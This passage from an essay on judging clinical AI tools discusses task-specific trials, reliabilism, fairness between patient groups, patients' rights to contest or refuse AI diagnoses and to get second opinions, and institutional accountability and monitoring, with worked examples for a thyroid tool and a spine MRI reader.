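His own standard is that a hospital should use a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. He also wants developers to test it on data from varied settings. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

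One of London's examples shows why the task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered these patients. The network's critics preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London would use the network only to predict who would die under the usual treatment, because its data supported only that prediction. That is sound advice, though a readable model makes it easier to notice the danger before someone uses the prediction for the wrong purpose.

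Some philosophers object that the most accurate software may not help patients most, because doctors have to interpret its output. Suppose one tool is right for 95 per cent of patients but gives no explanations, so doctors correct only 20 per cent of its errors and overturn 6 per cent of its correct outputs. Another is right for 92 per cent of patients but explains its outputs, so doctors correct half of its errors and overturn only 2 per cent of its correct outputs. By the formula for overriding, doctors would be right for 90.3 per cent of patients with the first tool and 94.2 per cent with the second.

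Explanations have often failed to help in experiments, so a hospital can't assume that the second tool would work this well. But the objection is a good reason to test software with the people who will use it. London already demands trials that measure patients' outcomes, and such a trial would favour the less accurate tool if doctors used it better.

Few clinical AI systems have passed this test. Most experiments on overriding counted correct answers to prepared cases, and the colonoscopy trials counted growths found rather than cancers prevented. The Swedish mammography trial came closer because it also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Finding more disease does not always help patients. Many small thyroid cancers would never have harmed the patient, so a trial of the thyroid tool would have to count needless biopsies and operations as well as late diagnoses.

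Trials are also slow. If a hospital waited ten years for survival figures, the company would have replaced the software several times. For low-risk tasks, it may be reasonable to accept earlier signs of benefit and collect outcomes while the tool is in use, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. A hospital that did this would have to acknowledge that it was still testing the software.

### A reliable method

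A trial shows how patients fare on average, but a doctor also has to decide whether to believe the system's result for a particular patient. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that she may believe the result if a reliable method produced it, even if nobody can follow the method's steps. For example, doctors could trust a chemotherapy dose from an imaginary program called dose-AI because it gets doses right most of the time.

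They doubt that explanations could replace such a record. Software that explains a black box usually gives a simplified picture of it, such as a heat map or a decision tree. Before the doctor can trust the picture, she needs a reason to think it represents the original program correctly. But the explaining software may be just as opaque, and using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem again.

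To judge whether a program is reliable, Durán and Jongsma adapt four kinds of evidence that Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed for computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects the main features of the model or is an artefact of some simplification in it.
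- **History of use.** They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the program and its results make sense.

The role of transparency in this account is unclear. Durán and Jongsma say that reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for showing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that several reviewers questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. In the more useful version of their view, an explanation is one more piece of evidence about a program, and a good track record can outweigh it.

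A tool with a good record may still be unreliable. One that has made no mistakes in 300 test cases could still be wrong for 1 per cent of patients, since a tool with that error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases. The record may also come from different conditions. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. They can reply that a record is evidence only for similar patients, equipment and uses, so a hospital must add its own tests. Reliability is then more expensive to establish but no less important.

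Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability is enough to justify acting on a result. If a reliable program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want to keep humans in the loop. Their argument is convincing when a correct prediction does not settle which treatment is right, but it is weaker for retinal screening, where people can decide in advance which results should lead to a referral.

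### Fairness between groups

A tool that is reliable overall may still make most of its mistakes on one group of patients. To check for this, an auditor compares error rates between groups, such as men and women or patients of different ages and ethnic backgrounds.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
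| Cases missed | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| False alarms | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% | 94.75% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |

The tool is right about nearly 95 per cent of people, and its accuracy differs by 2.5 percentage points between the groups. This is mostly because nine in ten people in each group are healthy, and the tool clears healthy people equally well in both. Among people who have the disease, the tool is six times as likely to miss those in group B as those in group A. The auditor therefore has to compare the groups on missed cases and false alarms separately.

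The comparison requires enough sick patients in each group. If only ten people in group B had the disease and the tool found seven, its true detection rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The auditor also has to compare the tool's output with the right outcome. An audit that checked the spending-based risk score against patients' actual spending, not their illness, could have found it equally accurate for Black and white patients. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) cites research on a widely used algorithm with this kind of racial bias. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

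Reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 people in one group and 50 of 1,000 in another. A tool detects 90 per cent of cases in both groups and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of healthy people in both. It is fair by these two measures, but its warnings are more reliable in the first group. There it flags 260 people, of whom 180 (69 per cent) are ill, while in the second group it flags 140, of whom 45 (32 per cent) are ill. As long as the disease is more common in one group and the tool raises any false alarms, no adjustment can give both groups the same detection rate, the same false alarm rate and the same share of flagged people who are ill.

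A hospital can still have good reasons to choose one standard of fairness over another. If a disease is treatable but kills people who go undiagnosed, detecting it equally well in every group matters most, and doctors can tell patients what a warning means for someone in their group. If the main danger is an unnecessary operation, false alarms deserve more weight. The hospital should choose the standard before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick whichever one its tool happened to meet.

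### What a patient needs in order to object

Even if a tool makes equally few mistakes in every group, some patients will receive wrong results. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that a right just to say "I disagree" is of little use. They argue that to challenge a diagnosis effectively, a patient needs information about four aspects of it. They divide this information into 13 items.

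| What she may contest | What the clinic must be able to tell her | A possible challenge in the thyroid clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data | What types of data the system used and where they came from | The tool read an old scan |
| Bias | What data developers trained the system on, who labelled them and which biases someone tested for | Few of the training scans came from people her age |
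| Performance | How accurate the system is, how testers measured this, which findings mattered most, what the alternatives were and what would lead to a new decision | A cyst was almost as likely as cancer |
| The division of labour | What the system did, what the professionals did and who is responsible | The endocrinologist accepted the warning without looking at the scan |

The clinic must always tell the patient that it used AI, but it needs to supply the other information only if the patient asks. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests how a doctor could cover the basics in 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor would mention the AI in one sentence, summarise its purpose and limits in plain language, and ask the patient to repeat the main points. An inspector could check whether the clinic can supply the other information by choosing a recent patient and asking for all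 13 items. The inspector could also count how many challenges led the clinic to reconsider a diagnosis, and how many changed it.

Contesting a decision is different from requesting human intervention. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a request for human intervention is not itself a request for a different outcome. The GDPR also lets the patient express her point of view, but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A clinician could therefore intervene, hear the patient's view and still leave a wrong diagnosis unchanged.

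Technical explanations of the software do not meet this need either. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, describe three reasons a patient might question a diagnosis: she wants to know how certain it is, it surprises her, or she suspects that something went wrong. If it surprises her, she needs to know why the doctor thinks she has one disease and not another, but many AI systems classify patients without explicitly comparing the possibilities. A heat map can show which part of a scan influenced the result, but not what about that part mattered. Even a general explanation can still give her grounds for a challenge, for example if she learns that the system relies heavily on a test she never had.

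Patients seem to want this power. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes focus groups in which participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI's recommendations and correct any they believed were wrong.

Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis as well as a program's, although the information they need will differ. This is their reply to the objection that their test holds software to a higher standard than doctors, who can't fully explain their own reasoning either. They also point out that their requirements don't force anyone to use less accurate software, since nobody has to follow the program's calculations step by step. In this respect their test is compatible with London's.

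A more serious weakness of contestability is that it depends on the patient noticing a possible error. If the thyroid tool wrongly clears a woman, she has little reason to object until she has symptoms. People who are very ill, or who find it hard to argue with doctors, may not object even then. Ploug and Holm describe their requirements as a minimum, so they can accept that a hospital must look for such errors itself. A clinic should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its software is accurate.

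### Refusing AI or asking for a second opinion

A patient who distrusts AI may want to refuse it rather than contest its advice. Ploug and Holm have also proposed a right to have physicians alone carry out diagnosis and treatment planning. They argue mainly that patients are also citizens, who may have rational concerns about AI's effects on society even if the diagnosis is correct.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only if the patient has a reasonable alternative. If 5 per cent of patients in Singapore refused AI for their spine scans, radiologists would need roughly 560 hours a year to read those scans, at about ten minutes each. Hospitals could manage this if they still employed radiologists who can do the work. Allowing refusals would be much harder to justify if it made other patients wait longer for urgent scans,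 and in a village with no specialist, patients who refused AI would get no diagnosis.

The limits of the right are also uncertain. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses British practice, says patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But professionals usually decide how to process samples, so it is less clear that a patient could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse her slides.

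In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), Ploug and Holm argue that refusing AI is a poor way for patients to protect themselves from a bad diagnosis. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but doesn't correct them, and she loses its benefits. As those benefits grow, more patients will probably give up this protection by accepting AI. A second opinion lets a patient use the AI and still have someone check its diagnosis. Ploug and Holm think the health service should have a duty to provide one.

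Ploug and Holm suggest that another AI system could provide this second opinion instead of a doctor, which might be cheaper and fast enough for urgent cases. The second system would have to be substantially different, because a program given the same data twice will normally repeat its mistake. Even different programs may share errors if their developers trained them on similar data. A hospital could check for shared errors by running both systems on data from past patients whose diagnoses it knows.

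Ploug and Holm also argue that patients should have a right to be offered a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to produce a better outcome than one involving a human. This right would let patients do without the clinician's judgement, which is nearly the reverse of the override view. It also partly answers Gerdes's (2025) warning about a "double paternalism" in which a doctor follows accurate advice that she doesn't understand and the patient follows the doctor. A patient who knows the system's record and can choose between the system, a doctor and a second opinion has more control, even if nobody can explain the advice.

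These rights are mostly proposals. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later call by Ploug, Holm and colleagues for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. It also describes a warning that such rights may not keep up with the fast development of AI.

### Making the institution justify itself

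Somebody has to carry out each of these tests. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that the institution that wants to use the system should do it. He examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human who oversees it and avoid answering for the harm.

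Green proposes a two-stage process for an agency that wants to use an algorithm in a decision. The agency must first justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Green wrote about governments, but his reasoning fits hospitals fairly well because patients seldom choose the software their hospital uses. Under the override view, the thyroid clinic can assume that the endocrinologist is a safeguard, whereas Green's proposal would require the clinic to show this before adopting the tool.

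A small hospital may not have the staff to gather the evidence Green's proposal requires, and public review could delay a tool that would help patients now. Members of the public might also reject a good system because it sounds alarming. Hospitals could reduce these problems by sharing the general evidence and testing only what differs locally, such as their scanners and staffing. Low-risk software would need a shorter justification. The proposal would still slow the adoption of some useful software, but Green offers it partly because agencies now adopt bad software too easily.

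A tool also has to be monitored after it is approved, and a single hospital may see too few cases to notice a decline in performance. Suppose the thyroid clinic sees 50 cancers a year, and a new scanner reduces the tool's detection rate from 94 to 80 per cent. The tool will miss seven more cancers a year, and the clinic may not learn of them until much later. Ten clinics that pooled their results would have a much better chance of detecting the problem.

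Some organisations have begun to ask for this kind of monitoring. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance that recommends continuing checks on AI tools and confidential reporting of safety problems. The same month, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Utah's agreement with Doctronic goes further by requiring monthly reports. In Europe, the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk medical devices will not apply until August 2028. It is too early to know whether these schemes make patients safer.

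### Where the tests disagree

A system can pass one test and fail another. In the screening example, suppose doctors without the tool would find 90 per cent of cases in group A and 68 per cent in group B. The tool raises these figures to 95 and 70 per cent. Both groups benefit, but the gap between them grows from 22 to 25 percentage points. Under a strict rule of equal miss rates, the hospital could not use the tool, and 47 more people would go undiagnosed, two of them in group B. It would be better to use the tool while the developers worked on detection in group B, provided the hospital set them a deadline and kept checking. If the tool had made detection worse in group B, its benefit to group A would not justify using it on everyone.

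Benefit can also conflict with the right to refuse. An automatic spine reader saves the most if the hospital no longer employs anyone to read the scans, but patients who don't want AI would then have no alternative.

The table applies these tests and the override view to the thyroid tool and to a version of Spine AI that works without a radiologist. The thyroid tool passes the override view before anyone has tested it, but fails institutional accountability until the clinic has tested the override. This version of Spine AI could pass every other test if good trials and monitoring supported it, but it would still fail the override view because nobody would check its grades.

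| Test | Thyroid tool, with an endocrinologist who can overrule it | Spine MRI reader, without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Override view | Passes | Fails, unless the surgeon checks the scan before acting on the report |
| Proven benefit | Evidence missing: a trial would have to count needless biopsies as well as late diagnoses | Evidence missing: the developers measured agreement and reading time, not patients' health |
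| Reliability | Evidence missing: the clinic needs the tool's record with similar patients and scanners | Promising, but the best results come from radiologists using the program, and it needs an independent test |
| Fairness | Evidence missing: the clinic needs miss rates and false alarms for each group | Evidence missing: the training scans came from four ethnic groups, but this doesn't show that error rates are equal |
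| Contestability | Passes if the clinic can supply the 13 items and will reconsider the result | Passes only if patients learn that no radiologist read the scan and can get a second opinion |
| Institutional accountability | Fails if the clinic relies on the override without testing it | Fails until the hospital has justified removing the radiologist and arranged to monitor the results |
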